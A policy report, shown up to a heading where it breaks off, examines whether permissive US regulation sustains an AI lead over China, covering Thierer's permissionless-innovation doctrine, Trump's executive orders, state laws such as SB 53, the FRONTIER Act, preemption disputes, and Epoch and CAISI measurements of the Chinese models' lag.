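# Can light regulation keep the United States ahead in AI?

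## The argument that light regulation keeps the United States ahead in AI

Many American officials, companies and policy scholars argue that the United States leads in artificial intelligence (AI) because of its permissive policy, under which developers can build and release new systems without prior approval and the government acts mainly after someone has shown harm. They say new rules would give the lead to Chinese rivals. This argument is central to much of the American debate over AI and has shaped federal policy since President Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Its supporters seldom lay out every step, but the full argument has five premises and a conclusion.

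1. The United States leads China in AI, but narrowly.
2. Light regulation produced that lead.
3. New rules would slow American developers materially.
4. China would not slow down, and would gain.
5. The lead is worth more than the harms that light rules leave unprevented.

So the rules should stay light.

Assessing premise 1 requires measurement, and assessing premise 2 requires historical evidence. Premises 3 and 4 are forecasts of what firms and governments would do under new rules, and premise 5 is a value judgment. The argument does not need premise 2, because heavy new rules might slow American firms enough to lose their lead even if that lead has nothing to do with regulation. Supporters still emphasize premise 2 because it would give light regulation a record of success.

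Later in this report, the part on measuring the lead tests premise 1. The parts on permissive policy, on the rise of American technology firms, and on money, electricity, talent and research test premise 2. The part on what AI rules cost developers tests premise 3. The parts on Chinese regulation, on chips and distillation, and on an American slowdown test premise 4. The parts on the use of AI and on whether the rivalry is a race test premise 5.

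### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It is a neural network, a mathematical function with at least billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers gather a vast body of text, computer code and images. A training program goes through it piece by piece, adjusting the numbers each time so that the network predicts the next piece a little better. Researchers then train the network to follow instructions, using worked examples, people's ratings of its answers and problems whose solutions a computer can check.

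All this takes compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips. Tens of thousands or more run for weeks or months in data centres that can draw as much electricity as a small city. Answering users' questions also takes compute, so a developer short of chips has trouble both making a model and selling it. Researchers choose the model's design and test ideas in many small training runs before the company commits to a large one.

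The developer then decides how to release the model. It can keep the weights, which are the model's trained parameters, on its own servers and sell access, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their best models. Or it can publish an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, and nobody can recall afterwards.

A rival does not have to repeat all of this work. One shortcut is fast following, which means staying close behind a leader by using its published methods, products and proven results. Another is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a more capable one. Google and Anthropic both published reports on distillation in February 2026, and Yusuf Mahmood cited them in testimony to the House select committee on competition with China. Governments use export controls, which limit sales of chips, chipmaking tools or computing services to foreign buyers,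 to try to hold a rival back.

A simple calculation connects premises 1, 3 and 4. Suppose the best Chinese model lags the best American one by *L* months, and new rules delay American developers by *d* months in total. If Chinese progress doesn't depend on American work, the lag shrinks to *L* − *d*, and China overtakes only if *d* is larger than *L*. If Chinese developers rely on American models and methods, the rules delay them too, by some fraction *k* of *d*, and the lag becomes *L* − (1 − *k*)*d*. For illustration, if the lag is six months and the rules cause a two-month delay, the new lag is four months when *k* is zero and five when *k* is one half. Premise 4 amounts to the claim that *k* is close to zero. If the delay recurs, its effect accumulates. With *k* at zero, rules that add two months of delay every year would eliminate the six-month lag in three years.

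### Where the argument came from

The argument rests on a doctrine that is older than the present rivalry over AI. Adam Thierer, then at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, published a book on it, *Permissionless Innovation*, in 2014 and an expanded edition in 2016. Thierer (2016) starts by asking whether the creators of a new technology must get officials' approval before they develop and deploy it, which he calls the permission question. The precautionary principle requires them to get approval by first proving the technology harmless. Under permissionless innovation, experiments may go ahead by default unless someone makes a compelling case that they will do serious harm, and society deals with problems as they appear.

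His main argument is that people learn by trial and error what a technology is good for and how to live with it, so a government that legislates against hypothetical worst cases also gives up the best cases. He thinks courts, social norms and existing law can deal with much of the harm afterwards. He adds that innovators can move around the world in search of friendlier rules, which he calls global innovation arbitrage. His argument already contains premises 3 and 4 in outline, although the extended comparison in his book is between the United States and Europe.

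Thierer allows an exception to the default. He notes that governments restrict uranium and bazookas, and he accepts precaution where a harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. Otherwise, whoever wants a rule bears the burden of proof and must also show by a benefit-cost analysis that the rule is worth having. Premise 5 keeps both the burden of proof and the exception. Much of the dispute over frontier AI is about whether the exception applies. Critics of permissive policy worry about models that could help someone build a biological weapon, or that their developers could no longer control. Such a harm would be catastrophic and perhaps irreversible, but nobody can put a firm probability or date on it, so it meets some of Thierer's conditions and may not meet others. A strict reader of his test would let development continue, while someone who thinks proof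 would come too late to be useful would not.

Trump made the removal of barriers to AI federal policy three days after his inauguration. Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), set the goal "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump had already revoked President Biden's order of October 2023 on safe and trustworthy AI. He now told officials to review everything agencies had done under it, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new goal. He also asked for an action plan within 180 days. Trump credited the American lead to free markets, research institutions and entrepreneurial spirit, which is a broader explanation than the argument that developed around the order, and he did not mention China in it.

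Vice President JD Vance made the causal claim a few weeks later in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (Vance, 2025). He said that American success in AI "is no accident" and that an "open regulatory environment" had encouraged firms to experiment and to invest on an unequalled scale, which is premise 2 almost word for word. His evidence was an estimate that over half of the roughly $700 billion the world would spend on AI in 2028 would go to the United States. The estimate shows where investors were likely to put their money, but it does not show whether regulation, deep capital markets or the location of the leading firms drew them there.

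For premise 3, Vance pointed to the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law. He said smaller firms had to pay for compliance or risk large fines, and that some had blocked European users to avoid both. Excessive regulation, he said, "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also warned that established companies often ask for safety rules because the rules protect them from newcomers. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, published the same day, welcomed the speech as a statement of permissionless innovation.

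The plan that Trump had ordered appeared in July 2025 under the heading "Winning the Race". In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the case for deregulation takes up about a page. AI, it runs, is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", whether in Washington or in the states. The steps that follow are more specific:

- The White House would ask businesses which federal rules hinder AI, and agencies would revise or repeal those that do so unnecessarily.
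- Agencies with AI money to give out would take a state's AI laws into account.
- Officials would review investigations that the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency, had opened under Biden, so that none rested on theories of liability that unduly burden AI innovation.

States could still pass "prudent laws", a phrase that leaves a lot to whoever judges prudence.

Of the plan's thirty policy headings, one concerns removing rules on AI and another faster permits for data centres, chip factories and power supply. Most of the others call for government action, such as strengthening the electricity grid, funding research, evaluating models and tightening export controls. The White House attributed large organisations' slow adoption of AI partly to complex regulation, but also to distrust and a "lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards". If that explanation is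 right, some clear rules would speed up adoption. Trump returned to the simpler argument against regulation in a December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where he accused his predecessor of an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

### Who makes the argument, and in which version

People who make the argument often shift between a strong version, in which regulation decides who leads, and a weak version, in which regulation is one factor alongside chips, electricity, money and talent.

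Thierer, who now works at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, comes closest to arguing that light regulation alone keeps the United States ahead. In R Street's *Winning the AI Future* (2025), the text of a talk he gave in August 2025, he credits light rules with America's win over Europe in the internet era, saying that the choice of policy "made all the difference". But he ends the talk with a list of other things the country needs, including competitive energy markets and the world's best data scientists and engineers, which suggests that light regulation would not be enough by itself.

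He supports premises 4 and 5 by pointing to the Chinese Communist Party's declared aim of dominating AI by 2030 and its heavy investment, and he warns that a Chinese victory would put free speech and open societies at risk. The declared aim is good evidence that Beijing intends to keep developing AI whatever Washington does. It is much weaker evidence of how much Chinese developers would gain from an American delay, which depends on how far they rely on American chips and models.

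Supporters of light regulation see the narrow US lead as a reason for urgency. Thierer (2025) headed his statement "China Has Caught Up" for an April 2025 House hearing on DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model had startled American developers that January. Testifying to another House panel in June 2026, Neil Chilson (2026) cited a *New York Times* report that Chinese models were closing the gap with those of Anthropic and OpenAI. The White House was more confident, calling the country the global leader in data-centre construction, computing hardware and models in its online summary of *America's AI Action Plan*.

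A shrinking lead supports premise 1 but is in tension with premise 2. If the lead shrank while American rules stayed light, light rules were not enough to maintain it. One reply is that the United States would have lost its lead sooner under heavier rules, which may be true but is hard to check. Another is that American developers are no longer so lightly regulated. In testimony in May 2025, Thierer described them as at risk of being squeezed between a "Brussels Effect" of European regulation and a "Sacramento Effect" of state and local mandates. The strength of this second reply depends on how much those rules burden developers in practice.

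The argument's best-known proponents in government are David Sacks and Ted Cruz. Sacks signed the action plan as the White House's special adviser for AI and crypto. In a public statement on the plan, reported by News From The States, he made a weak version of the argument, saying that to win, the country must lead in "innovation, infrastructure, and global partnerships". Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, tried in the summer of 2025 to save a moratorium on state AI laws with compromise language, but he failed and the Senate dropped the moratorium, Construction Dive reported.

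Business groups were mostly supportive, though for different reasons. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Richards (2025) praised Vance for shifting the conversation from safety to opportunity. In endorsements of the plan reproduced by the American Presidency Project, Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, welcomed its removal of roadblocks, while the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, highlighted infrastructure, permits and workforce training. By March 2026 some companies wanted a more active government. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Robotics Need US Strategy to Stave Off China, Industry Says* (2026) reports that Max Fenkell of the AI company Scale AI told a House subcommittee that winning takes "a whole-of-government approach".

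Supporters of the argument also disagree about how to hold China back. The White House wants stricter enforcement of export controls. The R Street Institute's *Congress investigates threats from China’s DeepSeek to U.S. national security* quotes Thierer telling the April 2025 hearing that America would not "bottle up all Chinese AI advances" with such controls. He relied on freedom to innovate at home. His position is at least consistent with the strong version of the argument, since someone who thinks regulation decides the outcome has less need of chip controls.

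The difference between the versions matters most when legislators are considering a particular rule. On the strong version, a legislator can reject almost any new rule without working out how much it would slow developers, because the lead itself is at stake. But this version is vulnerable to counterexamples, such as countries that regulate lightly and have no frontier developer, or a rival that regulates more heavily and still catches up. The weak version is much easier to defend, but it proves less. Someone who holds it has to ask how many months of delay a given rule would cause, whether more chips, power or visas could make up for the delay, and what harm the rule would prevent. They could oppose a licensing scheme for frontier models and still vote for a reporting requirement that is cheap to comply with.

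## What permissive policy means and how permissive US policy is

The definition of permissive policy contains two tests: whether developers can go ahead without prior approval, and whether the government waits for harm before it acts. A rule can pass one while failing the other. The possible policies run by degrees from the loosest to the strictest:

1. No special rules: developers answer only to the laws that bind every business, such as those on fraud and contracts.
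2. Liability after harm: a developer must pay damages or penalties when its model injures someone.
3. Disclosure duties: a developer must publish its safety plans and report dangerous incidents to officials.
4. Mandatory audits: an independent outsider must check the developer's safety work.
5. Licensing before release: officials must approve a model before anyone may sell or publish it, much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.

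Policy is permissive when developers can release a model without asking anyone and the law binds them only after harm occurs. A country with no special rules, or with liability alone, meets both conditions. Disclosure duties and audits meet only the first, because they bind developers before any harm occurs. Licensing meets neither, so a government clearly abandons permissive policy when it introduces licensing. The steps before that make its policy gradually less permissive.

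The scale measures how early the government intervenes, not how much its rules cost. A liability law with ruinous damages could discourage a developer more than a requirement to publish a safety plan the developer has already written.

### Four hard cases

A voluntary accord creates no legal duty, although it looks like regulation. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now wants federal agencies to use for AI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control the companies accepted. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure they don't hack into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and then an independent auditor or evaluator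 checks it again. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but they chose no common auditor or testing method.

The accord resembles mandatory audits on paper, but nobody can enforce it in court, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* explains. Trump called it only "morally binding", and the chief executives of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign. A signatory that dismissed its auditor might lose some public trust but would not break the law, so federal policy still has no special rules for AI. That could change, because the signatories left open the possibility of writing the four layers into law.

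A disclosure law that covers only the largest developers is harder to classify as permissive or restrictive. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model they release. The developer writes the plan itself, so the law mostly turns a company's own promises into duties. One drawback is that cautious lawyers may advise companies to promise less.

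SB 53 changes little for nearly every AI company in California, but it requires a handful to make disclosures. These duties pass the test of prior approval, since companies don't need permission before a release, but they fail the strict form of the other test. Prior approval matters more in the argument about China, because a licensing system delays each release until officials decide, while a company can write its safety report as it finishes testing.

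Faster permits for data centres should be measured separately from how lightly a government regulates AI models. The permits cover buildings and power lines, and a government could issue them quickly while still licensing every model. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 recommendations in Trump's plan under three pillars, one of which is infrastructure. If quick permits help American developers, that supports building more, but it doesn't show whether audits or disclosure would slow them down.

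The United States regulates chip exporters much more strictly than model developers. Companies need a government licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China, which is the strictest degree of regulation, while developers can build and release models almost freely. The export controls are compatible with a permissive AI policy as defined here, because the definition covers only who may build and release AI. But if they explain part of the American lead, that part is the result of a restrictive policy.

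### Federal orders and state laws

Congress has not passed a law governing how developers build or release frontier models. Federal policy consists of executive orders, voluntary agreements and laws that are not specific to AI, so it falls between having no special rules for AI and relying on liability after harm occurs.

The Trump administration came close to a much stricter policy in the spring of 2026. Previews of Anthropic's Mythos model had raised fears about how quickly attackers could exploit software flaws. According to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*, officials then considered requiring developers to get government clearance before releasing certain frontier models, and Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, compared the idea to a Food and Drug Administration review. Newsday (2026) reported that Trump postponed a signing ceremony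 for one version of an AI order because he feared that it could weaken the country's technological lead.

Trump signed a milder order on 2 June. It allows the government to examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026). The order also explicitly states that it gives no authority to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements (Alston & Bird, *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*, 2026). So the administration considered licensing and settled on a voluntary review, partly for the reason given in premise 3.

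Outsiders will find it hard to judge how voluntary the review is in practice. A developer that wants federal contracts may find it difficult to refuse an invitation to take part. In September a group of policy advocates asked Trump to publish the framework behind the review. Their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), objects to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier models.

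State law is stricter. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's pattern for the largest developers but gives them only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois legislators passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, in 2026. Two other California laws also apply to developers. AB 2013 requires them to publish summaries of their training data, and SB 942 covers watermarks on AI-generated content.

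Some states regulate the use of AI more than its development. Colorado's 2024 AI Act required companies to take reasonable care against discrimination when they used AI for decisions such as hiring and lending. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the law. Before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement in May 2026 that relies mainly on notifying the people affected. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, complained that the new law drops "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Connecticut, by contrast, added safeguards that spring with SB 5, which covers AI in employment, consumer systems and platforms for young people.

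American AI developers face disclosure duties in the states where their largest offices and many of their customers are, but almost no federal duties. Neither those states nor the federal government requires a licence to release a model. China is much closer to a licensing system, since its officials review many public chatbots before launch. The United States remains permissive in that it does not require prior approval, although companies above California's thresholds are still regulated.

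### The fight over preemption

Much of the American dispute is now about whether the states or the federal government should regulate AI. Supporters of light regulation tend to favor preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, because the states have regulated AI more than Congress has. Nathan Leamer of Build American AI, a group linked to an industry-funded political committee, told Semafor's *Debatable* in December 2025 that about 1,200 state proposals and laws would create a huge compliance burden and hand leadership to China.

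His figure mixes bills with laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025. States enacted 131 of them, about one in nine, and only a few of those apply to frontier models. A company operating nationwide still has to track all the bills, since any might pass, but it does not have to comply with 1,200 sets of rules.

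Congress has twice declined to stop states from regulating AI. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove Cruz's ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. House Republicans then tried to add a ban on such laws to the annual defence bill, but gave up in December. Members of both parties opposed these efforts. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, told Semafor that she wanted a national standard but thought states should be free to go further, citing Tennessee's laws protecting singers' voices and likenesses.

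After Congress refused to block state AI laws, Trump tried to do so by executive order. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme's money. Alan Butler, who heads EPIC, replied in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (Butler, 2025) that an order alone cannot block state laws. He is right about the basic law, because only Congress, or an agency using powers that Congress has given it, can displace a valid state statute. An order can only direct federal lawyers and money. By spring the Justice Department had formed its task force, but the Commerce Department's list of onerous laws had stalled, according to National Law Review.

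Political pressure worked better in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a bill requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans, report incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. It cleared a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader calling the bill "unfixable", and it died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Fiefia later unseated a sitting Republican senator in a primary with 69.5 percent of the vote, which suggests his position did him little harm with Republican voters there, although many things affect a primary.

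On 20 March, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in a four-page legislative framework that had no legal force. On 1 July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Under the doctrine of implied preemption, a court can set aside a state law that conflicts with federal law even if Congress never mentioned the states. But Congress has enacted no regulatory scheme for frontier AI, so the FTC would have to rely on more general statutes. EPIC told the agency that it had no authority to preempt state law.

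A bipartisan bill offered a more durable route. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would impose new federal duties on large developers, including audits every six months, and place a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build models (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought the bill as written was worse than nothing because of its preemption clause.

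The two sponsors moved the safety provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), and introduced it on 23 July. The duties rise with the size of the developer, as Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out:

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
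| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and spends at least $1 billion on AI development over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire an independent auditor every year and register with the government |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and spends at least $10 billion over 36 months | Give a licensed verification organisation continuing access to assess its safety work |

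A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second would need about 3,200 years to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations, and 10,000 such chips would need about 116 days. The threshold therefore covers very large training runs. It is a rough measure of how dangerous a model is, since developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires officials to consider these efficiency gains when they review the threshold, but it only lets them raise it, so they could not lower it to cover a dangerous model trained with little compute.

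The bill's strongest power is an emergency order that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This means a present or impending danger of mass casualties or at least $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing. This differs from licensing because a developer may proceed until the government makes its case. The power also resembles the exception Thierer allows for catastrophic harms, but he wants the harm to be highly probable, while the bill requires a "foreseeable and material" risk.

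Mandatory audits and emergency powers would make federal policy much less permissive for the biggest companies. To address concerns about innovation, the sponsors exempted most of the industry from the heavier duties. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, presents the spending thresholds as a way to let smaller innovators build new technology instead of dealing with red tape.

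In return, Section 9 barred states from imposing new obligations on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States would have kept their general laws, rules for AI users and protections for children. Rep. Lori Trahan's office named SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause targeted. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date in a statement carried by Capitol Releases, but asked Congress not to displace state laws before their replacements were ready. Timing was a problem because the bill gave large developers a year after enactment to publish their frameworks.

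On 19 November, after the midterm elections, Trahan released a summary of a new version of the bill that turns Section 9 into a federal floor, under which federal law displaces only weaker state laws. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July bill, describes a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. If the new version keeps that deadline, it would displace California's 15-day deadline, while a state that required reports within 24 hours could keep its rule. The comparison would be harder if a state law required faster reports but fewer audits, because someone would have to decide whether it was more protective overall. Trahan had not published the full text by the end of November, and Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

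A floor lacks much of what companies wanted from preemption. At a panel on 1 December, CCIA's chief executive Matt Schruers said the real question was whether the country had a harmonised approach. He cited laws that require websites to verify users' ages while limiting the personal information they may keep to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That is a good argument against contradictory rules, but his example concerns online safety, not frontier models. Two states that both want a published safety plan can usually accept the same document. Butler replied that Congress should match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve any direct conflicts. Fiefia thought Washington should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he opposed a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

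### Whether permissive policy can last

The November 2026 midterms gave Democrats majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll reported by Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. The question combined two issues, and a voter angry about electricity bills or a new data centre nearby may have no view on model audits. In a September AP-NORC poll about AI itself, 64 percent of Americans thought it was developing too fast. Neither poll shows which rules voters would accept, or whether they would still want them if they believed that China would gain.

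The new Democratic majorities won't be large enough to regulate developers over Trump's veto. If every member votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. Some Republicans are sympathetic. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, whose three leaders include Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican.

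Democrats also disagree among themselves. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), their proposals by 4 December included federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models and a "kill switch" that would let companies stop their systems after a breach. Senator Bernie Sanders, who caucuses with the Democrats, wants to ban superintelligence permanently. Lawmakers had not agreed on whether federal rules should preempt state ones. On the December panel, neither Butler nor Fiefia expected a comprehensive law within a year, and Schruers doubted that whatever passed would be comprehensive.

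Trump's policy is easy to reverse because it consists mostly of executive orders, which a successor could revoke as Trump revoked Biden's. Trump could also change his mind before then, as his administration's brief interest in clearance before release suggests. A serious accident might make him more likely to support such clearance, while a large advance by a Chinese developer might make him less likely to.

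Deadlock in Congress would not keep US policy permissive, because states can keep adding duties unless a federal law displaces theirs. In November, Democrats flipped six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. In Utah, Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill. Supporters of light regulation therefore need a federal statute more than their opponents do, and from January they will need Democratic votes to pass one. To get a single set of national rules, they would probably have to accept audits and incident reports as part of it.

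## What an AI lead is and how large the American lead is

People who say that the United States leads in AI may mean any of four things: that an American company has the best model, that the country has the most resources for making models, that its people and businesses use AI the most, or that it controls supplies every developer needs. Premise 1 is about the best model. China's position differs across the four, so evidence of one kind of lead is weak evidence of another.

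The American lead in resources is far larger than the lead in models. *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast episode from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's, but Chinese models only about six months behind. China has more of some other resources, such as electricity. Diffusion, or the spread of use, is a separate measure, since a country can use AI widely without making any of it. A government that controls the supply chain can withhold goods from other countries, as the United States does with advanced chips.

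Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that American debates confuse these senses. China trails on tests of the best models, she writes, but people still describe it as winning because it has more electricity or adopts AI faster. She thinks most of these advantages matter little to frontier progress, which is a fair objection to using them as evidence for premise 1. Someone who cares mainly about economic benefits could still regard adoption as the lead that matters.

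Counts of research output are weaker evidence. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024 and 15 from Chinese ones, while China led in AI papers and patents. These counts measure how much work is done. A country could publish the most papers without having a frontier model, and companies file patents for many reasons besides having invented something important.

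### Epoch's index and the seven-month lag

Researchers usually compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with answers they can score. A single benchmark soon stops being useful because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones solve nearly all of it. The *Epoch Capabilities Index*, from the research institute Epoch AI, therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of the benchmarks and the ability of the models together, so it can compare two models that took few of the same tests. It fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

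Epoch AI measures the gap in months by taking the best Chinese model on a given day and finding the last day on which the best American model scored no higher. Scores within one point count as equal. It repeated this for each day since 2023 and found that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. Every model at the frontier over that period was American.

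The lag reached its 14-month maximum in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. By the end of the data, around December 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, so the lag was about eight months. The lag grows by a day for every day without a better Chinese model and drops when one appears. A measurement taken just after a big Chinese release will therefore be smaller than one taken a week earlier.

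Epoch AI's newer estimate compares open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers do not release the weights. This is a reasonable substitute for comparing the two countries, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the American frontier models are closed. Epoch found that from 1 January to 28 May 2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points (90 percent confidence interval 7 to 11) and an average of four months.

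Those two results look inconsistent. The best score on the index has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since progress sped up in April 2024, an acceleration that Epoch AI puts at 90 percent. At that rate, 8 points should take more than four months:

- At 15 points a year, 8 ÷ 15 × 12 = 6.4 months.
- At 14 points a year, 8 ÷ 14 × 12 = 6.9 months.

Most of the discrepancy comes from Epoch's rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. Every score is an estimate, so Epoch recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. An open model counts as level with an older closed model if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of those recalculations. This test is lenient because a model that is probably a little worse can still pass. When Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose to six months.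 The small remaining difference is unsurprising, because the frontier advances in jumps and the conversion assumes a steady rate.

Kimi K2.6, for example, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. That was above GPT-5's 150 but below the 153.5 of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, so on best estimates Kimi was about five months behind at release. But its plausible scores ranged from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the 156.6 of Gemini 3.1 Pro, released two months before Kimi. A rule that treats the newer model as level whenever its plausible range includes the older model's score can easily shorten the lag by months. Six months is the better estimate of the average lag, while four months is roughly the point at which Epoch can no longer show that the open model is behind.

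### The US government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests models for the US government. CAISI (2026) reported in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the American frontier and performed about as well as GPT-5.

CAISI used nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. These are some of the results:

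| Benchmark | Availability | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (competition mathematics) | Public | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science questions) | Public | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | Public | 81% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | Public | 71% | 32% (partly estimated) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Semi-private | 79% | 46% |
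| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Private | 78% | 44% |

To combine such results, CAISI borrows from item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who answered different questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

The odds of success are the probability of solving the task divided by the probability of failing, or e^(θ − δ). When two models try the same task, its difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities. CAISI scales the abilities so that a 400-point difference multiplies the odds by ten. The ratio for a difference of *D* points is 10^(*D*/400).

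CAISI scored GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5 has about 14 times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task, since 10^(460/400) is about 14. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points. If the errors are independent, the multiple is probably between 11 and 18.

GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 14 times DeepSeek's, but how many more tasks it solves depends on how hard they are. On a hard task that DeepSeek has a 10 percent chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would have a 61 percent chance. Where DeepSeek has a 50 percent chance, GPT-5.5 would have 93 percent, and on an easy task the chances would be 90 and 99 percent. The same difference in ability therefore produces a 51-point gap on the hard task and a 9-point gap on the easy one, so comparisons that rely on easy benchmarks will make the two countries look nearly level.

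The formula assumes that one number can describe a model's ability at everything. The table gives some reason to doubt this, since DeepSeek trailed badly at hacking and puzzles but had almost caught up in mathematics. Part of the contrast arises because both models solved nearly all the mathematics problems, which left little room for a gap to show. But a model can also be relatively better at mathematics than at hacking, which an average doesn't show.

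CAISI found a smaller lag two months later. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, with GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. The two had similar overall abilities, which implies a lag of about six months. GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, in February.

### How Kimi K3 looked on different tests

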